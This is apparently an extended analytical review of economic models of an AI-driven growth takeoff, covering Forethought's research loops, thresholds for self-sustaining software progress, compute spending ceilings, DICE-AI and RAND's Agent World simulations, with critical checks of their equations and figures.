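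Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite weak links, the essential tasks that only people can do, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Trammell and Korinek describe a model that shows how fast this might have to be. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, all tasks are equally important, and each machine matches a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do half the tasks, people are the scarce input, because there are far fewer workers per remaining task than machines per automated task. If machines can do more than three quarters of the tasks, machines become scarce. Some people then work alongside them on automated tasks, and every extra machine frees a person for other work.

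Growth in this second situation behaves as it would under full automation, but only while the share of tasks that machines can do rises fast enough to keep ahead of their number. With 3,000 machines instead of 300, that share would have to be 97 percent. A faster build-out therefore makes this condition harder to meet. If compute grows tenfold but machines take on no new tasks, growth is again mostly limited by the weak links.

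### Software, chip design and chip production

The general condition does not distinguish between the kinds of research that improve AI, which differ greatly. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether each of three loops would accelerate once AI does all the work in it. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other programs. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips. Forethought measures each loop by r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, which plays the same role as the return to research above. A loop accelerates if its r is greater than one.

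Past efficiency gains in software give values of r from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers. Forethought also cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, it starts from an r of about 5 and multiplies by 60 percent, the assumed share of human thinking in hardware research. It then doubles the result, because developers can use better chips to train more capable models as well as to run more of them. It lowers the figure to about 4 because the easier discoveries come first, and somewhat further because current chips are approaching physical limits.

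Estimating r for chip production requires less evidence of this kind. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is already about one, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Forethought expects innovation to outweigh the growing difficulty of extracting raw materials, as it has in the past.

| Loops that AI runs | Forethought's probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
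| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Forethought adds the r values when loops run at the same time, so two loops with an r of 0.7 each would slow down on their own but accelerate together. The probabilities are Forethought's rough judgements, from a research note published for feedback, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops also share some weaknesses, so all three would be less effective if more intelligence turned out to help little with research.

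The loops that are more likely to accelerate would generally start later. Better software helps immediately on chips already installed, while a better chip design has to go into production first. Fully automating chip production requires robots that can build and run the factories. This loop is the most likely to accelerate but probably the last to begin, so a takeoff that depended on it could come much later than one that software alone could start.

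### Whether the loops can sustain themselves now

Forethought, like Davidson and colleagues, asks what happens after AI has automated research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether existing AI already makes the loop strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. Their rough calculation for the software loop suggests that this acceleration has not yet begun.

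They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so it doubles when the same model needs half as much. The condition is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on ECI) > 1

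Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They estimate the last term from the past relationship between training compute and ECI scores, which gives a value of 6.5. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

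The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency and adds 4.5 points, and the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again. That requires each point to make research roughly 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the experience of Anthropic, an AI developer. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, a little over half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching the threshold over those 16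 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates. It also covers only human work, while research needs compute for experiments as well. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

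Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average, and the gains have probably come mostly from recent models. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, those points would have been right at the threshold. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows the threshold each would imply if nothing else changed.

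| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. The two lowest estimates describe pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at small and large scale, while the highest covers all stages of development. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to rule out an acceleration, but it gives reason to doubt that one is under way. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill likewise call the numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

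An acceleration might not last, because AI may speed up only some parts of AI development, and the remaining parts would then limit overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until somebody finds a way to speed up the other process.

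*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this comparison, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covers a single well-studied task, so it provides little evidence about what agents could find in less explored areas.

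### How the technological loop depends on the build-out

Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has been much greater for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is now algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing while T stays at 10, but doubling T afterwards raises capability to 400. In an economy like this, automated research could produce excellent algorithms that lie idle until the build-out catches up. The evidence does not prove that ours works this way. Developers had every reason to look for methods suited to large runs while their compute was growing, and they might find better methods for small runs if it stopped growing.

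The calculation with the 15 percent threshold holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues include that loop in their theory and add its strength to that of the technological loop. If the technological loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loop has to supply the remaining 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If the economic loop works only by paying for more training compute, the same figures imply that each ECI point would have to raise output by about 7 percent. A gain of 16 points would then nearly triple output, and GDP has not grown anywhere near that much.

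Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that output in their model can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so the economic loop may be far stronger inside the industry than in the economy as a whole. Part of that growth would have happened without better models, as more customers learned to use the existing ones. Investors also fund most of the companies' spending, and they may withdraw their money before AI earns enough to replace it. One company can buy more chips without affecting their price, but when all of them expand at once they may push up P_C, so more spending buys less additional compute.

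## How a spending ceiling and a slowing build-out delay takeoff

In the doubling example, AI labour matched human labour after ten years because someone kept paying for more of it. If all the growth has to come from chips, doubling the compute stock every year while chip prices fall by 15 percent means spending 1.7 times as much each year (2 × 0.85). Suppose this spending starts at 0.3 percent of output, which Sytsma takes as roughly the 2025 level. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, it reaches 3.9 percent of output after five years and about 50 percent after ten, or nearly a third if we count the output that AI adds by then. Spending would probably hit an investment ceiling well before that, meaning an upper limit on s_C, which can come from saving, finance, physical supply or policy.

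### Why the stock grows more slowly at a fixed share

Once s_C stops rising, purchases still grow with output, and falling prices make the money go further. But a larger stock also has more worn-out equipment to replace. We can follow both effects through the value of the stock, V = P_C·K_C. If prices fall at rate π, the law of motion becomes

yearly change in V = s_C·Y − (d_C + π)·V

Now let v be the stock's value as a fraction of yearly output, and let output grow at rate g. Then

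yearly change in v = s_C − (d_C + π + g)·v

Here d_C is 15 percent, the figure in Sytsma's table of parameters (his text gives 10), and g is 2 percent. A 15 percent price fall over a year is a continuous rate of 16.25 percent, because −ln 0.85 is 0.1625. The three rates sum to 0.3325, so v stops changing when it equals s_C/0.3325, or about three years of spending. From then on, the value of the stock grows with output at 2 percent, and the quantity of compute grows at 2 + 16.25 = 18.25 percent, which compounds to 20 percent over a full year.

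The next table shows how the stock approaches this rate after the investment share jumps from 1 to 3 percent of output and stays there.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate of the stock (%) | Spending that only replaces old equipment (%) | Stock compared with staying at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 49 | 24 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 23 | 39 | 2.6 times |
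| 10 | 19 | 44 | 2.9 times |
| Long run | 18 | 45 | 3.0 times |

The boom in the first two years comes from the jump in spending. It fades even without spending cuts, so extrapolating from those two years would badly overestimate the stock of AI infrastructure in year ten.

### How many years a higher ceiling saves

Before the feedback phase, a higher ceiling eventually gives a larger compute stock that grows at the same rate as before. It therefore moves the date of takeoff by a fixed number of years. If the ceiling is m times higher, the stock reaches any given size earlier by

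years saved = ln(m)/(g + π)

Doubling the spending ceiling brings takeoff forward by 3.8 years, tripling it by about six years (ln 3/0.1825), and raising it tenfold by 12.6 years. These are upper limits, because the stock needs time to adjust. For example, a level that the economy reaches two years after tripling its investment share would have come only 3.7 years later without the increase.

Depreciation affects the size of the stock but not the long-run growth rate. With depreciation at 30 percent instead of 15, the stock is 31 percent smaller and reaches any given level about two years later.

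This calculation depends mostly on falling chip prices. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the stock would grow only as fast as output, at 2 percent a year, and tripling the ceiling would bring the takeoff forward by 55 years. Sytsma simulates only 20 years, and the price doesn't reach its floor in that time. If the price kept falling by 15 percent a year, it would reach the floor after about 28 years, and a takeoff that had not happened by then would be much harder to reach through hardware.

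### The ceiling in the feedback phase

Once AI output pays for more AI, the ceiling also lowers the growth rate. In the reinvestment formula from the previous section, growth plus depreciation is proportional to s_C^(1−a). With a at 0.35, halving s_C cuts that sum by 36 percent (0.5^0.65 ≈ 0.64).

Growth itself falls by more than that, because depreciation stays the same. In the earlier example, with B/P_C at 20 and depreciation at 10 percent, an investment share of 2 percent gave growth of 21 percent a year, while a share of 1 percent would give 10 percent. After ten years, the economy with the higher ceiling would be nearly three times as large as the other.

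A lower ceiling also delays the start of this phase. Reinvestment sustains growth only if B·s_C/P_C is high enough, so if s_C is halved, each unit of output spent on compute must buy twice as much AI labour. If better software and cheaper chips double that amount every two years, reinvestment starts to sustain growth two years later.

### The doubling example with a slowdown

Suppose AI labour still doubles every year for five years, but then grows at the continuous rate of 18.25 percent. Everything else in the example stays the same.

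| Year | AI labour as % of human labour | Output | Growth in the year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 102.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 102.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 105.0 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 19.8 | 112.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 129.8 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 102.6 | 158.1 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 123.1 | 168.4 | 6.5 |

In this scenario, AI labour matches human labour after about 24 years instead of 10, and growth passes 6 percent in year 25 instead of year 8. Growth levels off at about 13 percent a year, compared with 57 percent when the doublings continue. AI's contribution to growth drops by more than half in year 6 and doesn't recover until about year 12. People living through those years could easily conclude that AI had failed to deliver the expected economic gains.

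The 24-year figure assumes that the stock's growth drops immediately from 100 percent a year to 18.25 percent. Yearly spending is about 84 percent of the stock's value at the faster rate and 33 percent at the slower one, so the drop means investors cut spending by about 60 percent relative to output. If spending's share of output merely stopped rising in year 5, the stock's growth would fade over several years, as in the earlier table, and AI labour would match human labour in about year 19. The example also leaves out the extra chips that AI's own contribution to output would pay for, which would bring that date forward by another year or two.

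### What software progress does to the delay

The calculation so far counts only growth from hardware. If software efficiency also triples every year after year 5, and AI labour rises in proportion, its continuous growth rate increases by ln 3, from 0.18 to 1.28. AI labour then takes 2.7 more years to match human labour, instead of 19, and does so before year 8 even though the build-out has slowed.

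How much hardware limits matter depends on how fast software improves, and estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found algorithmic efficiency improved two- to sixfold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and compares models' scores with their training compute. Among the models with the best algorithms, it finds a gain of about ninefold per year, with estimates ranging from threefold to fortyfold.

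*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that any single rate of software progress applies. It cites an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. But it calculates that the gain for very small training runs could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better hardware. The table applies several of these rates to the example, and its last column adds software progress to the growth rate in the date formula.

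| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Years from 3.2% to parity with human labour | Years saved by tripling the investment share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 6.0 |
| 1.35-fold | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A spending ceiling delays takeoff by months rather than years at any of the higher rates. But there are several reasons to think the table understates the importance of hardware.

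The estimates mostly concern the compute needed to train a model, but the amount of AI labour depends on the compute needed to run it. A method that cuts training compute by two thirds may not reduce the compute needed to run the model.

Progress may also come in bursts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Because the average rate of progress includes these two discoveries, it is a poor guide to a five-year period that may have no comparable ones.

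Software progress may depend on the build-out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast assumes that growth in the time horizon stays proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. It applies this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown delays the most demanding milestones longest, because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

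Under the same rule, if software efficiency in our example triples in a year when the compute stock doubles, it would grow by only about 30 percent in a year when the stock grows by 18.25 percent. AI labour would then need about seven more years to match human labour, instead of 2.7. The rule is probably too pessimistic at the extreme, because it implies that software progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

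*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI research could still speed up by itself in the extreme case where both compute and the number of human researchers are fixed. For this to happen, AI must take over more research tasks and also do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output only about sixfold at the elasticity Tadepalli uses, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to spread across more work.

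Tadepalli measures each requirement as a return to research, which must be above one. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95 percent interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49 percent of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out the compute that developers need for experiments and for training new models, so if the build-out halts, the chance of acceleration could be lower than 49 percent.

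### Three ways to limit spending

A ceiling on spending as a share of output lets spending rise as the economy grows, but a ceiling on the absolute amount, such as a fixed budget or a fixed supply of electricity for new data centres, does not. In a third case, the share falls as the compute stock grows, perhaps because the most profitable uses of compute come first. The table compares the three cases in the example, starting from year 5 and without software progress. In the third case, s_C is assumed to halve whenever the compute stock doubles.

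| Limit on spending | Long-run growth rate of the stock (%) | Years from 3.2% to parity with human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of output | 18 | 19 |
| Fixed amount of money | 16 | 21 |
| Share halves when the stock doubles | 9 | 38 |

While output grows at only 2 percent a year, a ceiling on spending as a share of output differs little from a ceiling on the amount spent, so early spending data would hardly distinguish the two. The difference becomes large in the feedback phase. If the share is fixed, higher output funds more compute, and growth keeps speeding up as long as chips keep getting cheaper. If the amount is fixed, higher output funds no extra compute, so the economic feedback loop stops. The compute stock then grows only as fast as chip prices fall, and output growth eventually settles at that rate plus the gain from better software. Growth of 16 percent a year would still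 be a takeoff, but it would not be explosive, and it would end when prices stopped falling.

The falling share of output spent on compute has the same effect as a fixed budget. When AI does nearly all the work, output grows roughly in proportion to the compute stock, so if the share halves each time the stock doubles, total spending stays constant.

### DICE-AI and the best path of investment

The share might also fall without any ceiling, because investors see better uses for their money. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, let the model choose the path. They add an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and call the result DICE-AI. In each period, a planner who wants to maximise people's welfare over time divides output, after climate costs, between consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment:

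AI capital next period = (1 − δ)·AI capital now + AI investment

Here δ is the depreciation rate, which is the same for AI capital and ordinary capital. The model has no limit on the AI share and no adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding capacity quickly. AI capital raises output by speeding up technological progress and by automating tasks, which increases capital's share of income.

Ye and colleagues find that the best AI share first falls and later rises. To explain why, they run the model with one benefit of AI at a time. When AI only speeds up technological progress, the share declines over time, because early returns are high but ideas become harder to find and each further unit of AI adds less. When AI only automates tasks, the share generally rises, because automation takes decades to have its full effect. When AI does both, the decline dominates at first and the rise later.

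In the model's modest scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth in output per person stabilises at about 2.1 percent a year. Without climate damage, the best share of output to devote to AI is about 2.1 percent in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100. In the other scenario, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 percent a year by 2100. The best share in 2100 is then 5.1 percent if climate policy is weak and warming reduces the returns on AI, or 12.7 percent if governments keep warming below 2°C.

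In the industrial-revolution case, the planner also invests heavily from the start. For 2025, Ye and colleagues report about $40 billion of spending on emission cuts, or $0.002 per dollar of AI investment. These rounded figures imply roughly $20 trillion of AI investment that year, far more than the world actually spent. The money comes partly from ordinary investment, which falls so low for a while that factories and buildings elsewhere wear out faster than firms replace them. A build-out on this scale can therefore slow the rest of the economy before AI makes up for it.

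DICE-AI is more useful for studying how investment changes over time than for dating a takeoff. Ye and colleagues chose its parameters to match published growth estimates and past industrial revolutions, so its growth rates are largely an assumption. Growth stays below the 6 percent threshold used above in both of its futures. The model also leaves out the fast depreciation of chips and has no separate price of compute that falls by 15 percent a year. It does show that a falling AI share isn't necessarily a sign of failure, because even a planner who knew that AI would eventually transform the economy might reduce that share for a time.

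### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a later RAND report, models a race between two economic blocs in which AI can fully replace human labour. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that keeps growing by itself until the follower can no longer catch up. Investment appears in the equation for hardware:

yearly change in h = ψ + μ·y − q·h

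Here h is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's hardware capacity to the follower's, and y is the same measure for income. ψ is a temporary head start. μ measures how strongly an income lead turns into new hardware, and q is the rate at which a hardware lead erodes through imitation and the follower's investment.

The equation puts no cap on spending, so a larger income lead always produces a larger hardware lead, in the same proportion. The last term works like depreciation, so if the income lead stays constant, h grows more slowly and settles at μ·y/q. With q at 0.15 and an income lead of five to one, the leader ends up with 2.9 times the follower's hardware if μ is 0.1, but only 3 percent more if μ is 0.003. These two values of μ are the ends of Sytsma's range. The higher one corresponds to spending 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort, and the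 lower one to spending 0.3 percent, close to worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

Hardware limits how widely the leader can use AI. In the model, deployment slows in proportion to how far the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. Technology then improves only through the AI that the available hardware can run. But this limit loosens as the leader's income pays for more hardware, so the shortage can become an advantage over a poorer rival who also faces it.

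When hardware is scarce and other capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows by itself if

b·μ > p·(q − μ)

where b is how much wider use improves the technology and p is the rate at which a technological lead erodes. Suppose p and q are both 0.15. If μ is 0.1, b only has to exceed 0.075. If μ is 0.05, it has to exceed 0.3. If μ is 0.003, it would have to exceed 7, while the highest value that Sytsma considers is 1. In this example, a low rate of reinvestment prevents the runaway lead altogether instead of postponing it.

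Sytsma simulates the race between the two blocs over 20 years and records when the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. This takes about ten years on average if technological leads reinforce themselves, as in an explosion of AI research, and longer if the lead grows through reinvestment in hardware. Of the simulations that reach the 100-fold gap, 96 percent involve a self-reinforcing technological lead and 4 percent depend on hardware reinvestment. This split largely reflects the assumptions, because about five eighths of the range from which Sytsma draws the relevant parameter already makes technological leads self-reinforcing. The model tracks only the gap between the blocs, which would stay small if both took off together, so these times are not estimates of when a takeoff would begin.

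Slower investment in ordinary capital mainly delays the 100-fold gap between the blocs. When one bloc has a six-month head start, the gap reaches that size within 20 years in 53 percent of simulations if capital adjusts quickly and 45 percent if it adjusts slowly. The share of simulations in which the blocs converge again barely changes, at 20 and 22 percent respectively.

Restricting the build-out directly has a larger effect, but only in some cases. Sytsma tests a package of measures that begins once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The package cuts μ by a fifth, makes hardware shortages more restrictive, and weakens the leader's technological progress. Where technological leads do not reinforce themselves, the medium version prevents the 100-fold gap in 68 percent of cases and delays it by about five years in the rest. Where leads do reinforce themselves, it prevents the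 gap in only 6 percent of cases, and the average delay is less than a year.

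## The RAND simulation with a fixed share of output spent on compute

Sytsma compares Tool World with Agent World using a model of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045, calibrated mostly on American data. The share of output invested in compute stays fixed within each run, at a value between 0.3 and 10 percent, so we can see how long a steady build-out takes to raise growth.

### How the model turns chips into workers and researchers

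In Agent World, each unit of compute runs χ AI agents, and each agent does the work of ω people. Some agents produce goods and services, while others do research and raise the level of technology, A. Both groups raise output, and since the share of output spent on compute, s_C, is fixed, higher output pays for more compute. Agents can do whole jobs from 2025, but there are few of them at first because each one needs a lot of hardware.

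Sytsma adds a further feedback, which he calls self-replication. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit of compute rises as compute gets cheaper:

χ in year t = χ in 2025 × (P_C in 2025 / P_C in year t)^η

η lies between 0.1 and 1. If it is 1, halving the price of compute doubles the number of agents that each unit can run. The same money also buys twice as many units, so it pays for four times as many agents. Sytsma calls the year in which this feedback begins the takeoff year, but it need not be a year in which economic growth rises.

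Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = c·R·A^φ

In Tool World, research effort R is the number of human researchers multiplied by a factor between 1.1 and 1.9, because AI tools make each researcher more productive. The compute stock does not appear in Tool World's equations for output and research, so buying more chips there does not affect growth. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents in research, with each agent counted as ψ people. The main text puts ψ between 1 and 10, but the parameter table and the appendix put it between 1 and 20.

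The exponent φ is 0.45. In the equation as printed, a positive φ makes each researcher add more to A as knowledge accumulates, though not enough to keep percentage growth constant. Sytsma's text says instead that a positive φ makes new ideas harder to find. Under the printed equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R·A^(−0.55), so the return to research is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is three to five times the economy-wide estimates of one third and three fifths given earlier. With a minus sign in front of φ, the return would be about 0.7.

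Without AI, research effort in the simulation grows by about 2.4 percent a year, and A initially grows by 0.9 percent. Over 20 years, the printed equation gives average growth in A of 1.09 percent a year, and the version with the minus sign gives 1.00 percent. Sytsma reports 1.1 percent, so he probably ran the printed equation, which is an optimistic model of research. Neither version produces the moderate slowdown in technology growth that he describes in the same footnote.

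φ can also shift by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research. With the printed equation, an upward shift helps research, whereas Sytsma describes it as an extra bottleneck. The range is symmetric, so this confusion changes how one reads individual runs more than it changes the averages.

### When the two economies separate

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different random combination of the uncertain inputs.

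| Scenario | Mean growth per year (%) | Median growth per year (%) | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.55 |

The last figure is an average, and a few extreme runs raise it. In some runs, Agent World's output ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's, and a single run with 1,000 times the output adds 1 to the mean of 1,000 runs. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65 percent larger than Tool World's in 2045.

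In most runs, Agent World starts to pull away within 10 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2040. Growth must then be fast to produce the 20-year averages. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year until it pulls away and still averages 4.6 percent over the 20 years. Its growth must average 7 percent in the second decade if it pulls away after ten years, or 13 percent in the last five years if it pulls away after 15. Either way, the economy passes the 6 percent threshold used earlier for a takeoff after at least ten years of ordinary-looking growth.

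Growth accelerates most after 2040, in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. By 2045, growth in these runs exceeds growth in Tool World by more than 15 percentage points according to the report's introduction, at least 25 according to its summary and more than 30 according to its results section. These figures are lower bounds, so they can all be true. Agents raise growth only slightly in runs where they make up less than a quarter of researchers.

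Sytsma attributes this pattern to research. He says ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and only a very large number of agents can overcome this. In the runs with at least 90 percent agents, technology growth dips below its initial rate around 2040 and then recovers to 1.4 times that rate by 2045. He also reports that the level of technology roughly quadruples over the 20 years, which requires average growth of about 7 percent a year. If technology growth started at the calibrated 0.9 percent and never exceeded 1.4 times that, the level of technology would rise by less than 30 percent. Both results can be true only if technology growth in these runs is already several percent a year at the start.

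Grouping runs by the share of agents in research also does not isolate the effect of research. The runs with the most AI researchers tend to have abundant compute and cheap agents, so they have many AI workers in production too. Once AI does nearly all the work, the reinvestment formula from earlier applies. Even without better technology, a unit of output buys twice as much AI labour every two to four years, depending on η, and growth keeps rising as long as compute gets cheaper. Growth would therefore accelerate sharply even if agents did no research.

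### Which inputs set the date

To find out which inputs matter most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap between the two worlds from the inputs. He then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of compute, χ, mattered most. The compute investment share and the research productivity of agents were also highly predictive, and the other inputs mattered much less.

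A simplified calculation shows how these inputs affect timing. It assumes that output is $180,000 per worker and grows by 1.4 percent a year, and that a unit of compute is one H100 chip at $30,000. It sets χ to 0.005, s_C to 5.15 percent, ω to 5.5 and η to 0.55, the midpoints of their ranges. Ignoring the growth that AI itself adds, AI labour matches human labour after about 14 years, in 2039, which agrees well with the full simulation. The table shows how far that date moves as each of these four values varies across its range, if compute keeps getting cheaper.

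| Input | Range | Difference in the date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per unit of compute, χ | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 26 |
| Compute investment share, s_C | 0.3 to 10 percent | 13 |
| Work per agent, ω | 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Strength of self-replication, η | 0.1 to 1 | 8 |
| Start of self-replication | 2026 to 2030 | almost none |

A tenfold change in any one of χ, s_C or ω moves the date by 8.7 years. χ matters most in this calculation only because its range is the widest, and the same is probably true to some extent in the simulation. The ranking therefore reflects both how uncertain each input is and how strongly it affects the economy.

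The results also depend on how the draws are spread within a range, which Sytsma does not specify for χ. If he drew values evenly between the two ends, the median χ is 0.005. If he drew evenly across powers of ten, the median is only 0.0003, and AI labour would typically match human labour about ten years later.

The year in which self-replication starts barely matters because the multiplier on χ depends on how far the price has fallen since 2025, whatever the starting year. A run in which self-replication starts in 2030 therefore immediately has as many agents per unit of compute as one in which it started in 2026, and the two remain equal from then on. Sytsma chose the range of starting dates based on public predictions by AI developers and forecasters, so the simulation cannot forecast when self-replication will begin.

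In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to too little compute and inefficient agents. Part of the shortfall may also come from a missing term in the equations. AI tools boost human researchers in Tool World, and Sytsma's overview of the model includes the same boost in Agent World, but the printed research equation for Agent World omits it. Under that equation, an Agent World with hardly any agents would do less research than Tool World.

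### How much hardware an AI worker needs

Sytsma bases his range for χ on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. American federal employees work an average of 5.7 hours per calendar day, so an agent as efficient as a brain would need about 2×10^19 operations for a day's work. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, such as an H100, could therefore do the daily work of about four such agents if it ran for 24 hours. Yet Sytsma's range implies that one agent needs between 100 and 100,000 of these machines. Even 100 machines would be about 400 times the brain-based requirement, and his only justification for the range is the uncertainty about future AI designs.

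Recent estimates of how many AI agents existing hardware can run also suggest the range may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of research summaries, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of frontier models at once. At 100 H100-class chips per agent, 33 million agents would need 3.3 billion chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI counts running copies of a model, while χ counts agents that can fully replace a worker, which may need far more computation.

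The model also has no separate term for better software. The number of agents per unit of compute rises only through self-replication, by at most 17.6 percent a year. If software raised χ by 35 percent every year from 2025, the slowest rate of software progress in the previous section's table, AI labour in the simplified calculation would match human labour after about eight years instead of 14. If software tripled χ every year, it would take about three years.

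These dates assume that AI can already do whole jobs, a capability that χ does not measure. A low χ may partly make up for this assumption by keeping the number of agents small in the early years. But in that case the low χ is a rough substitute for missing capability, and the 10 to 15 years before the economies separate are a poor guide to how long hardware alone would delay a takeoff.

### What an earlier takeoff is worth

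Sytsma also estimates the value of starting self-replication one year earlier. For each run, he takes the year-over-year increases in output from the year before self-replication starts until 2045, discounts them to the present, and adds them up. The next table gives his results as multiples of output in the first year. The last column shows the same calculation for an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, with 2028 as the starting year.

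| Discount rate (%) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Steady growth of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median value is 60 percent of a year's output, or about 5 percent a month, which Sytsma puts at $1.4 trillion a month for the United States. But his method moves the whole path of output forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without AI. Even with no takeoff at all, the method would produce the values in the last column, which equal his fifth percentile at every discount rate.

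Within the model, starting self-replication a year earlier has a much smaller effect. If it starts in 2027 instead of 2028 and η is 0.55, there are about 20 percent more agents in 2027 and the same number in 2028. Even if AI did a tenth of all work by 2027, the extra agents would raise that year's output by about 1.3 percent, plus whatever the extra investment later earned. The 60 percent figure is better understood as the value of having next year's economy a year early.

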